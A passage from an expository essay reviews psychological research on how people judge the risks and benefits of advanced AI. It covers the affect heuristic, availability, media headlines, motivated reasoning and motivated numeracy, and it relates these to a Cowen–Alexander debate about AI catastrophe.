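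The effect was also much stronger from risk to benefit than from benefit to risk. According to the replication's estimates, people who read about high risks rated the risks about 2.8 points higher and the benefits about 1.75 points lower than people who read about low risks. Perceived benefit therefore fell by about 0.6 points for each point that perceived risk rose. The texts about benefits changed perceived benefit by about 2.3 points but perceived risk by only 0.5 points, or about 0.2 points for each point of benefit. If the same is true of AI, a warning about its dangers would make it seem a good deal less useful, while praise for its usefulness would do little to make it seem safe. Telling people that AI is mostly hype would also do little to make it seem dangerous, which fits skeptics who think AI is neither very useful nor very dangerous.

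A feeling about AI counts twice if it shifts judgments of both risk and benefit. Suppose the evidence supports a rating of 6 for each. Someone who dislikes AI might add a point to the risk and take 0.6 points off the benefit, which puts the risk 1.6 points ahead. Someone who likes AI might do the reverse, which puts the benefit 1.6 points ahead. Both started from the same evenly balanced evidence, but each now sees a fairly easy choice.

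Efendić and colleagues report correlations of −.87 in the American sample and −.84 in the British one, compared with −.74 in the original study. (A correlation runs from −1, where one quantity always falls as the other rises, to 1, where they rise together.) These correlations are large, but each comes from only twelve data points, one for every pairing of a text with a technology. Each point summarizes a whole group of people, so the correlations don't show how closely the two judgments go together in an individual.

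These results also don't show that feelings are responsible. The replication, like the original study, measured how the ratings changed but didn't test whether a feeling carried the effect from one rating to the other. Efendić and colleagues suggest that people may simply hear "risky" as another word for "bad" and "beneficial" as another word for "good". *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, a paper on how researchers elicit such judgments, offers another possible explanation. People usually rate risks and benefits side by side, and the comparison itself may push the two ratings apart. Participants in the replication also rated both risks and benefits.

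The texts had a real effect, except in the low-benefit condition, but its cause is uncertain. For a debate about AI, the effect may matter more than the cause. A person who hears only about the dangers will probably come to doubt the benefits too, whether because of a feeling or because of how they understand the word "risky".

### Fear and anger

The affect heuristic distinguishes only between good and bad feelings. Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner argued in 2001 that two unpleasant emotions, fear and anger, can have opposite effects on how people judge risks. They expected fearful people to be pessimistic, because fear comes with a sense that events are uncertain and out of one's control, and angry people to be optimistic, because anger comes with a sense of certainty and control.

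*Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments* (Lu, Efendić and Feldman, 2025) repeated three of Lerner and Keltner's experiments as a registered report with 780 Americans. The results supported the theory for optimism in general and for optimism about positive events and about ambiguous events. Here, an event is ambiguous if it isn't obvious how predictable or controllable it is, whereas economists use the term for unknown probabilities. The theory failed for optimism about negative events and for willingness to take risks. A new prediction about hope also failed. Hope is pleasant but, like fear, comes with little certainty or control.

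The failures make the theory hard to apply to AI. An AI catastrophe is ambiguous in Lerner and Keltner's sense, but it is also extremely negative, so one result suggests that fear and anger should affect how people judge it and another suggests that they shouldn't. Going ahead with AI under uncertainty also means taking a risk, and fear and anger didn't predict risk-taking. The theory may well explain why anxious people expect less good from the future in general, but it gives little reason to think that they want to stop AI or that angry people want to build it.

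### Liking and disliking AI

There is plenty of evidence that people who see more risk in AI also see less benefit. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) surveyed a representative sample of 1,100 Germans about 71 things AI might do in the next ten years, such as improving our health or deciding about our death. Each participant rated 15 of them for risk, benefit and overall value. Across the 71 topics, average risk and average benefit correlated at −.52.

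This figure is weak evidence about the affect heuristic, because the topics themselves differ. One topic was that criminals will misuse AI, which is a harm, and another was that AI will promote innovation, which is a benefit. Even a person with no feelings about AI would rate the first as riskier and less useful. There were also exceptions, such as AI art, which participants thought would be fairly safe and close to useless, much like the technologies in the low-benefit texts.

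The correlation across people is more relevant. Participants who rated AI as riskier on average also rated it as less beneficial, with a correlation of −.64. A little of this could be chance, since some people happened to get more of the unpleasant topics. But most of it probably reflects a difference between people who see AI as mainly good and people who see it as mainly bad, which the affect heuristic would produce.

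*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) later compared these 1,100 people with 119 academics who work on AI. The weights in the table estimate how much a person's overall rating of AI changes when their rating of its risk or benefit rises by one unit and the other stays the same. The average ratings are on a scale from −100 to +100.

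| | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between risk and benefit | −.64 | −.30 |
| Weight of risk | −0.36 | −0.20 |
| Weight of benefit | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Average risk rating | 35 | 19 |
| Average benefit rating | −5 | 15 |

Benefits counted for about twice as much as risks among the public and about three times as much among the researchers. The researchers' judgments of risk and benefit were also less closely linked. Differences in perceived risk statistically accounted for about 41% of the variation in perceived benefit among the public but only 9% among the researchers. This may be because people who know more about AI rely less on a general feeling about it. But the study team found most of the researchers through professional contacts and publication lists, and two-thirds of them lived in Germany, so they may not be typical of AI experts. People who have chosen to work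 on AI also have reasons other than knowledge to play down its risks.

People who give risk less weight aren't always less cautious. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared 52 people from Germany with 60 from China. The Germans were more cautious about AI overall, but risk had less weight in their overall ratings (−0.34) than in those of the Chinese participants (−0.46). These were small convenience samples, so the exact figures don't mean much, but they illustrate that how much risk people see is separate from how much it affects their overall view of AI.

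A correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit does not show that a feeling causes either one, because trust could produce the same pattern. People who trust AI companies may expect them to make useful products and keep those products under control, while people who don't may expect neither. The judgment could also come before the feeling, the reverse of what the affect heuristic requires. Someone who concludes from the arguments that AI is dangerous and not worth it will probably stop liking it. To show that feelings come first, researchers would have to change how people feel about AI without telling them anything new about it, and none of these surveys tried to do that.

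The affect heuristic also doesn't easily explain people who think AI could cure most diseases and could also kill everyone. They would rate both the benefits and the risks as high, which a single good or bad feeling can't explain. With a correlation of −.30, many researchers could still hold both views. The affect heuristic probably matters more for a person who has just heard about superintelligence than for one who has spent years arguing about it.

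### How many examples, or how easily they come

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the availability heuristic in 1973. Their standard example is a person who judges the risk of a heart attack in middle age by thinking of acquaintances who have had one. The person might go by the number of cases they remember or by how easy it feels to remember them.

People usually recall more examples when recalling them feels easy, but not always. Researchers could ask half of a group to list two ways AI could cause a catastrophe and the other half to list ten. The people who listed ten should end up more worried if the number of examples matters, but they may end up less worried if the feeling of ease matters, because anyone who runs out of ideas after the sixth may decide that there can't be many ways for a catastrophe to happen.

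Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann (2012), in *How Do People Judge Risks*, tested whether people's judgments of risk are better predicted by the number of examples they can recall or by the dread they feel. They asked 33 students at the University of Basel to compare every pair of 24 cancers and say which kills more people in Switzerland each year. The students also reported how many people they knew who had died of each cancer, and answered questions that measured how much dread it evoked. A second study, with 85 students, used 41 causes of death that ranged from floods to heart disease. The table shows how often each student's memories and dread correctly predicted their answer, for pairs where both gave a prediction.

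| Question | Recalled deaths | Dread |
|---|---|---|
| Which cancer kills more people? | 74% | 54% |
| Which of the mixed causes kills more people? | 82% | 77% |
| On which cancer should the government spend more to save one life? | 60% | 62% |
| On which of the mixed causes should it spend more? | 78% | 75% |
| Which of the mixed causes is the higher risk? | 79% | 77% |

Guessing would be right half the time. Recalled deaths predicted answers better than feelings did when the question was about how many people die, and about equally well when it was about money or "risk". So the wording of a question about AI could matter. Asking for the probability of a catastrophe may lead people to rely on their memories, while asking how risky AI is may lead them to rely more on their feelings.

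Pachur and colleagues also found that students often couldn't judge by recall alone. Most knew few people who had died of anything, and they recalled more deaths from one cause than the other in only 25% of the cancer pairs and 29% of the mixed pairs. In the second study, the model that best fitted the most students (35%) was one in which people compare the deaths they can recall and use dread only when that comparison doesn't favor either cause. The next most common, which best fitted 32%, was one in which people add recall and dread together.

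Nobody knows anyone killed by a superintelligence, so people who judge risks by the examples they remember would see AI as a smaller threat than a danger they have experienced, such as a pandemic that killed a relative. Nobody has experienced a nuclear war between superpowers either, so remembered examples wouldn't make one seem more threatening than the other, and people's judgment could depend on which they dread more. The same person can therefore seem calm or alarmed about AI depending on the comparison.

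Across all 41 causes of death, the number of cases the students could recall from the media did not improve predictions of their judgments once the researchers took personal experience and dread into account. Taken alone, the estimates for homicide and asthma do look like an effect of the media. The students could recall an average of 80 homicides from the news, films and novels but no deaths from asthma. They gave both causes the same median estimate, 50 deaths a year, although asthma kills about twice as many people in Switzerland.

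These were correlations, mostly among young women. *How do People Judge Risk?* (Efendić, 2021) reports an experiment with 143 Americans and eleven causes of death. For each cause, participants tried to name either two or eight people they knew who had died of it, and half the time they also saw an unpleasant picture, such as a car crash. Asking for eight names rather than two raised the median estimate of yearly deaths from 25,000 to 30,000 and made participants willing to spend a quarter more public money to save one life. The pictures had no effect on either measure.

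The result favors the idea that people judge by how many examples they recall rather than by how easily they recall them. Naming eight dead acquaintances is hard, so if participants had relied on ease, the deaths should have seemed rarer. But the request for eight names may have suggested that such deaths are common. The study is also a poor test of feelings, because the pictures made participants feel worse by only about one point on a 100-point scale and so had little chance of changing anything else.

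Participants couldn't name anyone in 63% of the judgments, and for those judgments Efendić found no effect of either the request or the picture. People likewise have no past AI catastrophe to recall. The evidence that recalled cases influence people's judgments comes from risks that have such cases, so it may not extend to AI catastrophe.

### The trouble with ease

The best-known evidence that ease of recall affects judgment comes from a 1991 study by Norbert Schwarz and colleagues, who asked people for either six or twelve examples of times they had been assertive. The people asked for twelve rated themselves as *less* assertive, even though they had come up with more examples. Apparently they took the difficulty of finding examples as a sign that they weren't very assertive.

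Hundreds of similar experiments followed. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, pooled 263 studies from 142 papers and found a medium-sized effect. They estimated that publication bias might account for up to a third of it, leaving about *d* = 0.4. People's reports of how easy the task felt accounted for only a third to a half of the total effect, so the rest needs another explanation.

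Two large studies later failed to find the effect. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) describes both. In the first, David Yeager and colleagues (2019) repeated twelve psychology experiments with a large, nationally representative sample of Americans. All gave the expected result except the assertiveness experiment, which had 1,325 participants. The second was a preregistered study in 2021 with 659 participants. The differences calculated from the test statistics were about *d* = 0.06 and *d* = 0.09, neither statistically significant. If the true effect were *d* = 0.4, studies of this size would almost certainly have detected it.

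Two failures could outweigh 263 studies because most of the 263 were small. Replication Index, a blog that checks psychological research for publication bias, reanalyzed the pooled data and found that seven results from groups of fewer than ten people had raised the estimate. Six came from a single dissertation that had split 198 children into many tiny groups. With larger studies given more weight, the estimated effect was almost exactly zero. In a new analysis of published experiments, 83% had a statistically significant result, but the blog's model estimated that only 8% would have had one if researchers had published every experiment they ran.

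The blog post concludes that there is no credible evidence for the effect. That seems right for ratings of one's own assertiveness, which both large studies tested. But a few minutes of listing examples may not shift people's settled opinions of themselves. The post identifies a few stronger results from judgments where participants had little to go on, such as how expensive a store was or what a trip to England was worth. Judging the future of AI is more like making those judgments than like rating one's own personality. A large preregistered study could still find that ease of recall affects judgments about AI, but for now it would be unwise to explain anyone's view of AI by how easily catastrophe comes to mind.

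### Is catastrophe easy to imagine?

If availability affects people's views of AI, the simplest prediction is that it makes them calm. No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can remember one, but everyone can think of inventions that frightened people and turned out fine. The hundred harmless inventions in Alexander's reply to Cowen are far easier to recall than his other base rate, the dozen human-like species that a smarter relative replaced. But a lack of memories is poor evidence that extinction is unlikely, because nobody alive could remember a human extinction however likely it was.

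Cowen argues the opposite in his March 2023 essay. He writes that destroying is easier than creating, so people who try to reason about the future from scratch get more pessimistic the longer they talk. They can describe destruction with almost no explanation, but to describe a good future they would have to explain how a whole society would work after an enormous change. He thinks this makes catastrophe more convincing than it should be.

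Cowen has a point that catastrophe is easier to describe, but his reason, that destroying is easier than creating, is also a reason to expect more destruction if it is true. A clock can break in many more ways than it can work, so someone who says that a randomly rearranged clock will probably be broken isn't biased. Cowen needs to show that catastrophe is easier to describe than its likelihood justifies, and he doesn't try to.

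The case for catastrophe also may not be easy to follow. In the same passage, Cowen makes fun of nine-part arguments for doom that depend on eight new concepts. Such an argument is hard to keep in mind, so if people were convinced by what comes to mind easily, it should convince almost no one. The most likely explanation is that people can easily picture a world without humans, but find it much harder to imagine which system does the damage, how it gets the power to do it, and why nobody switches it off. Catastrophe may therefore seem very plausible to someone thinking about the outcome and far-fetched to someone asking how it would happen.

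Experiments on imagination give some support to this idea. In 1985, Steven Sherman and colleagues asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. Imagining familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, made students think they were more likely to catch it. Imagining symptoms that were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver, made them think they were less likely to. The study is old and small, but it suggests that asking skeptics to imagine an AI takeover in detail could make it seem less likely to them.

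*I Can See Clearly Now*, a paper about imagination and climate risks, describes a more recent experiment in which Bø and Wolff compared people who imagined future terror attacks with three other groups. Imagining the attacks didn't increase the perceived risk. Terror attacks may already be so vivid that another minute of imagining them adds nothing. The same could be true of AI, after decades of films about machines that kill people.

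The paper also points to research in which people judging a risk relied much more on its severity than on its probability. A vivid picture of an AI catastrophe might therefore affect a person's judgment by making the catastrophe seem worse, even if it doesn't seem any likelier. Two people could agree that the chance is tiny or unknown, but the one who pictured something more horrible would be more willing to give up the benefits of AI to avoid it.

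### What headlines do

Most people get their picture of AI catastrophe from the media, and researchers have directly tested the effects of such coverage in experiments. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments conducted in the first half of 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as biased decisions, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real ones, rewritten with ChatGPT in the style of *The New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone.

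The catastrophe headlines made people more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the increase was 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or 6% to 7% of the scale's range. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, where the increase was 0.31 points and was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the large number of hypotheses.

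Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI is already causing, and they found no consistent sign that it does. In every group, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophe, even right after reading five headlines about the end of humanity.

The word "capable" makes the main result hard to interpret. Participants rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" the outcome, so a higher rating could mean they now thought AI *could* end humanity or that it *would*. The researchers noticed the problem after the first experiment and added a separate question about what would happen within ten years. Their article gives no figure for how much the catastrophe headlines changed the perceived likelihood of catastrophe on that question. The difference between "could" and "would" matters for this debate because Cowen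 and Alexander agree that AI could cause extinction but disagree about how seriously to take the possibility.

Even a clear effect on likelihood ratings wouldn't have to be a bias. Leading scientists' fear of extinction is relevant evidence, so a person who learns of it from a headline can reasonably become a little more worried. To isolate availability, the researchers would have to remind people of something they already knew. Their public data could help test the affect heuristic, because one group read only about AI's benefits. If a good feeling lowers perceived risk, as it seemed to in the replication with nuclear power and gas, that group should have rated catastrophe as less likely than the control group did.

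The small effect of headlines doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that media cases hardly influenced the Swiss students. The students were judging diseases and accidents, some of which had killed people they knew. People have no experience of AI catastrophe to compare with what they read, so the media may influence them more. An effect of a quarter of a point from five headlines could add up over years of reading or fade within a day. The experiments measured it only once, shortly after people read the headlines.

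Headlines about catastrophe also push all their readers in the same direction, so they could help explain the disagreement only if the two sides read different things, with one side seeing mostly warnings and the other mostly breakthroughs. That is quite possible, since people choose what to read and websites then show them more of it. But people may choose articles that match what they already think about AI, in which case their opinions came before the headlines.

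## Motivated reasoning: reading the unknown as one wishes

An opinion people already hold may determine which headlines about AI they read, which outcomes they list and which choice they call doing nothing. In the motivated reasoning explanation, people with such an opinion handle evidence so that it favors a conclusion they want for reasons other than its truth.

Motivated reasoning can easily explain opposite conclusions, because the two sides only have to want different things. But if you are free to guess what someone wanted, you can explain any conclusion they reach. The explanation is therefore worth very little without evidence that wishes change how people read information, and separate evidence of what people in the AI debate wish for. Most of the experiments are about politics, not AI.

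### Wanting something isn't enough

The standard account comes from the psychologist Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). Kunda was responding to critics who had argued in the 1970s that every supposed case of wishful thinking could be explained without appealing to people's wishes. For example, a student who blames a bad grade on an unfair exam may be protecting their pride, but if they have always done well before, an unfair exam may also be the most plausible explanation.

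Kunda's reply was to describe how a wish could influence a belief:

1. A person wants to reach a particular conclusion.
2. They search their memory for facts and rules that support it, and may combine these into a new theory.
3. If the result looks good enough to persuade a neutral observer, they accept the conclusion.
4. If they can't find enough support, they give the conclusion up.

People search their memories one-sidedly, but the search feels objective because they don't notice that they would have remembered different things if they had wanted a different answer.

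An experiment by Rasyid Sanitioso, Kunda and Geoffrey Fong shows that people's wishes influence how they see themselves, but only within limits. They led some students to believe that extraversion is an advantage and others to believe that introversion is. Both extraverts and introverts rated themselves as more extraverted when they thought extraversion was the advantage. But extraverts still rated themselves as much more extraverted than introverts did, whichever trait they thought was the advantage. In a related study, students who thought introversion was desirable were quicker to recall times when they had behaved like introverts, as you would expect if people search their memories for evidence of what they want to believe.

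Vague questions leave more room for motivated reasoning. Most people think they are above average in many ways, and David Dunning and colleagues found in 1989 that this tendency is stronger for traits with no fixed meaning, such as sensitivity. You can call yourself sensitive because you cry at films or because you notice when a friend is upset. Participants flattered themselves less when they were given a specific definition.

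"Nobody knows how advanced AI will turn out" is about as vague as evidence gets. A neutral observer could accept either default, going ahead until someone shows that AI is dangerous or waiting until someone shows that it is safe. A person's wishes could therefore determine which default they adopt without their noticing.

If people read the unknown as they wish, the two sides should disagree much less about things they can check, such as how often today's chatbots get facts wrong, than about superintelligence. They probably do, but this would only weakly support motivated reasoning, because people also rely more on their earlier beliefs when evidence is thin, whether or not they want those beliefs to be true.

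Kunda also reviewed studies of people who wanted to be accurate. Participants who expected to justify their judgments to others thought more carefully and were less prone to several biases, but only if they knew this before seeing the evidence. In some experiments, though, incentives or appeals to be accurate failed to remove a bias, and in one the extra thinking made people's predictions worse. All of this research was done well before preregistration became common, so the individual results should be read with some caution.

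### Two readings of the same range

Suppose a panel of experts puts the chance of an AI catastrophe between 1% and 40% but doesn't say which part of the range is most likely. Readers then have to decide for themselves.

People often interpret the same uncertainty differently. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review of how people react to uncertain information, describes a study in which Branden Johnson and Paul Slovic told Americans about a chemical in drinking water. The most likely cancer risk was one in a million, but the true risk could be as low as zero or as high as ten in a million. About half of the participants believed the highest number was correct, even though the message gave one in a million as the best estimate.

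In *Seeing What You Want to See*, Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues (2017) asked whether people's wishes affect how they read a range of possible values. The team had earlier shown people ranges for various quantities and asked which values within them were more likely. Most people thought either that all the values were equally likely or that the middle ones were more likely, while a few favored the two ends. The two 2017 studies found that people's motivations and worldviews influenced their answers. For example, people read a range about global warming in a way that fitted what they already believed about it.

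The effect remained after the researchers accounted for participants' skill with numbers and ability to solve unfamiliar problems, so misunderstanding ranges doesn't fully explain it. But it weakened when the researchers made the correct reading clear. According to *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, they did this with a graph, and in one case the effect disappeared.

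Of all the experiments on motivated reasoning, this is the closest match to the argument about AI, because everyone had the same information and it was vague in the same place. But the evidence comes from only two studies by one team, and a belief about global warming isn't the same as a wish. A person with good reasons to expect little warming could sensibly favor the lower end of a range.

The invented numbers from the discussion of ambiguity aversion can illustrate how much a reading could matter. Building advanced AI is worth +20 if it goes well and −100 if it ends in catastrophe, and delaying is worth 0. Three people see the same range of 1% to 40% for the probability of catastrophe. One thinks the values at the bottom are the most likely, with likelihood falling steadily toward the top, one thinks all values are equally likely, and one thinks likelihood rises steadily toward the top.

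| Most likely part of the range | Average chance of catastrophe | Value of building | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bottom | 14% | 3.2 | Build |
| No part | 20.5% | −4.6 | Delay |
| The top | 27% | −12.4 | Delay |

None of them has rejected the panel's range or made an arithmetic mistake, yet the person who favors the bottom of it builds while the others delay.

An ambiguity-averse person would also give extra weight to the top of this range, but researchers could distinguish the two habits if the panel also gave a range for the harm that a pause would cause. An ambiguity-averse person should give extra weight to the top of both ranges. Someone who wants a pause should give extra weight to the top of the range for AI and the bottom of the range for the pause, and someone who wants AI to go ahead should do the reverse. Researchers could run this experiment with a single questionnaire.

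The remedy that worked for Dieckmann and colleagues can't be used for AI, because nobody knows what the correct graph looks like. A panel could show how its members' estimates are spread across the range, which would at least stop readers from imagining a consensus at one end. But readers could still decide that the members they agree with are the sensible ones.

Words leave even more room for interpretation than numerical ranges. The United Nations' climate panel, the IPCC, uses "very likely" for a probability of at least 90%. When David Budescu and colleagues asked readers what the phrase meant, the typical answer was about 65% to 75%, and answers varied with people's beliefs about climate change. Alexander raised the same problem when he complained that Cowen's "distant possibility" could mean almost any number. A hopeful reader and a fearful one can both agree with the phrase without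 discovering that they interpret it differently.

### Nanotechnology, before most people had an opinion

In 2006, the public knew roughly as little about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, as many people now know about superintelligence. *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008) used nanotechnology to test what happens when people first learn about a new technology. The final version appeared in *Nature Nanotechnology* as *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009).

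About 1,500 of the 1,862 Americans in the sample read only a brief, neutral description of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read a paragraph about possible benefits, such as faster computers and better treatments for disease, and one about possible risks, such as materials harmful to inhale and invisible monitoring devices. Everyone then judged whether the benefits would outweigh the risks, on a four-point scale.

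The researchers had also measured two aspects of each person's worldview. Individualists think people should mostly look after themselves without interference, while communitarians put the needs of the group first. Hierarchs are comfortable with differences in rank and authority, and egalitarians are not. According to the theory of cultural cognition, people find it easier to believe that activities they admire are safe and that activities they look down on are dangerous. If so, individualists will play down the risks of a new technology because they admire business and private initiative, and hierarchs will do the same because they see warnings about technology as attacks on the people in charge.

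These are the average answers, where a higher number means a more favorable view:

| Group | Description only | Description, benefits and risks |
|---|---|---|
| Individualists | 2.62 | 2.73 |
| Communitarians | 2.70 | 2.54 |
| Hierarchs | 2.64 | 2.72 |
| Egalitarians | 2.67 | 2.58 |
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |

The information had almost no effect on the average, but it widened the gap between the groups. If the same happens with AI, a government that sends every household a balanced leaflet about superintelligence might divide the public further rather than produce a better-informed consensus.

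The effect is small, though. Individualists and communitarians who read the extra paragraphs ended up 0.19 points apart, about 6% of the length of the scale. The divergence between hierarchs and egalitarians wasn't statistically significant by the usual threshold, even though the researchers used a lenient test that checks only for a difference in the predicted direction. People who were both hierarchical and communitarian had the least favorable view after reading the paragraphs (2.47), which doesn't fit the theory very well because hierarchy is supposed to make people less worried. Individualism seems to account for most of the pattern.

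People who know a technology well may see less risk in it for reasons other than their knowledge. Among those in the survey who read only the description, 81% of the people already familiar with nanotechnology thought its benefits would outweigh its risks, compared with 47% of the rest. But the familiar group was also less worried about mad cow disease, private gun ownership and pornography, which knowing about nanotechnology would not explain. Some other trait probably made these people both curious about new technology and relaxed about risk. The same may be true of the AI researchers in the German survey who saw less risk in AI than the public did.

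It isn't clear that anyone in the nanotechnology experiment reasoned badly. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* that even experts find it hard to say how the risks and benefits of such a technology should be weighed. Two people can read the same paragraphs, weigh the risks differently, and both be reasonable. To identify errors in reasoning, researchers need a question with a correct answer.

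### A table with a correct answer

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, found one. They showed participants the results of an imaginary study of a skin cream, in a table like this:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

People who used the cream did worse than people who didn't. Of the 298 who used it, 74.8% got better, compared with 83.6% of the 128 who didn't. You have to compare percentages instead of counts to see this, and most people don't. Judged by counts, the cream seems to work, because many more of its users got better than got worse, and more people got better with it than without it, though more people used it in the first place.

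Other participants saw the same numbers presented as the results of a gun control study. Some of them saw the column headings swapped, which changed the correct answer from gun control working to gun control not working. Kahan and colleagues reported two findings, and much of the later confusion comes from treating them as one.

One interpretation is that politics biased the answers. Liberals were better at finding the correct answer when it favored gun control, and conservatives were better when it didn't. Answers about the skin cream didn't split along political lines.

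The study also found that people who are good with numbers did much better than others on the skin cream question but were more politically divided on gun control. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people use their ability selectively, to defend what their side believes, a claim known as motivated numeracy. Many of the leading figures on both sides of the AI debate are very good with numbers, and if the claim is true, that skill would be a reason to trust them less.

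### The bias is real, but numerate people aren't more prone to it

The best test so far is *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023). Kahan and one of his co-authors had suggested that earlier replications failed because their samples were small and unrepresentative. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore recruited 2,355 people from a nationally representative American panel, after checking with one of the original researchers that the panel was good enough. They preregistered the study, used the original numbers, and added health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes to the original topic of gun control.

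People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to get the answer right when it suited their politics. The difference was still 8.1 points after the researchers accounted for what each person already believed about the policy. This adjustment matters because someone who strongly expects gun control to work could have a reason other than political loyalty to doubt a table that suggests otherwise. People's prior beliefs had a separate effect of about 6 points.

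Numerate people were no more biased than anyone else. They did better than other people by the same amount whether the correct answer was welcome or unwelcome. On gun control, the original topic, they seemed less biased. Loyalty made a difference of 19 points among people with below-average numerical ability and 2 points among the rest, although the contrast between the two groups could have been due to chance.

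Researchers disagree widely about how often motivated numeracy has been replicated. In 2020, Connor and colleagues listed four successful replications, one of them by Kahan and Ellen Peters themselves. Three years later, Stagnaro and colleagues counted one independent success, six failures and three mixed results. They classified Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021), *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, as mixed, while other researchers describe it as a failure.

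Part of the problem is that people use the name "motivated numeracy" both for the political bias and for the finding that numerate people are more polarized. Connor and colleagues, for example, asked 746 people, most of them British, about a table on immigration policy and radicalization, after each person had spent about ten minutes researching either that subject or medical treatments online. They had planned for 1,600 participants but ran out of money. They reproduced only the political bias, but in one sentence of their summary they say that they reproduced the motivated numeracy effect and that numerate people were not more polarized.

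It is fairly clear that people misread data to fit their attitudes, but not that numerate people do so more. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, found the bias but no sign that numerate people had more of it. Washburn and Skitka (2018), in *Science Denial Across the Political Divide*, found that liberals and conservatives both misread results that conflicted with their attitudes. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* (2024) reports the bias with climate change data but gives no firm answer about numeracy.

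The bias evidently doesn't appear on every controversial subject. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022) showed 1,114 Americans tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and other pandemic topics. Republicans and Democrats interpreted the tables about equally well on every topic, even though Americans were arguing heavily about the pandemic at the time.

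Paying people for accuracy is another useful check, because someone may know the correct answer but give the wrong one out of loyalty to their side, and payment gives them a reason not to. In 2022, Chung, Govindan and Pechenkina published a study of how incentives affect motivated numeracy, also using pandemic topics. Stagnaro and colleagues count it among the failures to replicate.

Political party may also be a poor guide to what people want to believe. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (2024), which also failed to reproduce motivated numeracy, found that political outlook was only weakly related to the belief that gun control increases crime, with a correlation of 0.24. Even the skin cream question wasn't neutral, since 57% of those asked about it expected a new cream to make rashes worse. Party is presumably an even poorer guide to what people hope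 is true about AI, so researchers studying motivated reasoning about AI should ask people directly which answer they would prefer.

### Checking only the bad news

Even if motivated numeracy were real, it might not be motivated reasoning. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024), a philosophical critique, reconstructs Kahan's account of how the effect arises and concludes that people in it have plenty of motivation to reason but don't engage in motivated reasoning.

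People's wishes can affect whether they do a calculation without distorting the calculation itself. For example, a numerate supporter of gun control glances at the table, and it seems to show that gun control works. She is satisfied with that answer, so she moves on. If the table had seemed to show the opposite, she would have looked again, worked out the percentages and found the correct answer.

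Someone who corrects only the mistakes she dislikes ends up with one-sided beliefs. A skeptic about AI risk might search a nine-step argument for catastrophe for a weak step and, with nine to choose from, usually find one. The same skeptic might immediately accept that new technologies have always worked out in the end. A worried reader might check a reassuring forecast line by line but let a frightening one pass. Each criticism may be sound, so neither person will find the error by rereading their own objections, because it is in the arguments they didn't check.

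Considering competing interpretations of the data before answering may help. When Ballarini and Sloman made participants do this, the numerate ones were more likely than others to choose the correct interpretation, even if it contradicted their beliefs. They could recognize a good reason for an unwelcome conclusion once they saw it, but they hadn't looked for one without being prompted.

### Is one political side more closed-minded?

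Psychologists have argued for decades about whether conservatives are less willing than liberals to change their minds, whether both are equally unwilling, or whether extremists of any kind are the most unwilling. Supporters of all three views eventually ran a study together, an arrangement called an adversarial collaboration. Forecasters have used the same arrangement to study AI risk.

Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes*, began with a list of 44 ways to measure rigidity. The opposing researchers could agree on only one, which measures how far people change a belief when they see evidence for or against it. They then tested pairs of political statements on a separate group of about 2,000 people, so that neither political side would find the set easier to accept. A colleague who had not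 published on any side of the debate analyzed the data.

In two preregistered studies with a total of 6,181 Americans, conservatives were only slightly more rigid than liberals (about *d* = 0.05). The average conservative was more rigid than about 52% of liberals, where 50% would mean no difference. People with extreme views were also very slightly more rigid on most of the measures.

The studies measured how much people changed their minds, not why, so they don't directly test motivated reasoning. A person may hold on to a belief because they like it or because the new evidence is weak. But the results make it hard to argue that a whole political camp can't respond to evidence, and anyone who says this about the risk-concerned or the risk-skeptical would need much better grounds than a general impression.

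### What each side is supposed to want

Accusations of motivated reasoning are common in the AI debate. Dan Kahan notes in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that expert scientists are sometimes prone to it, and warns that people may end up seeing it only in those who disagree with them.

Critics who accuse AI developers of motivated reasoning point mostly to money, since the developers' salaries, shares and careers depend on AI going ahead. Developers also have a personal reason to dismiss the danger, because an engineer who came to believe that AI might kill everyone would have to accept that their own work was helping to bring this about. Skeptics outside the industry may have no money at stake, but if they believed in the danger they would have to live with the fear, so they too have something to gain from deciding that it is remote.

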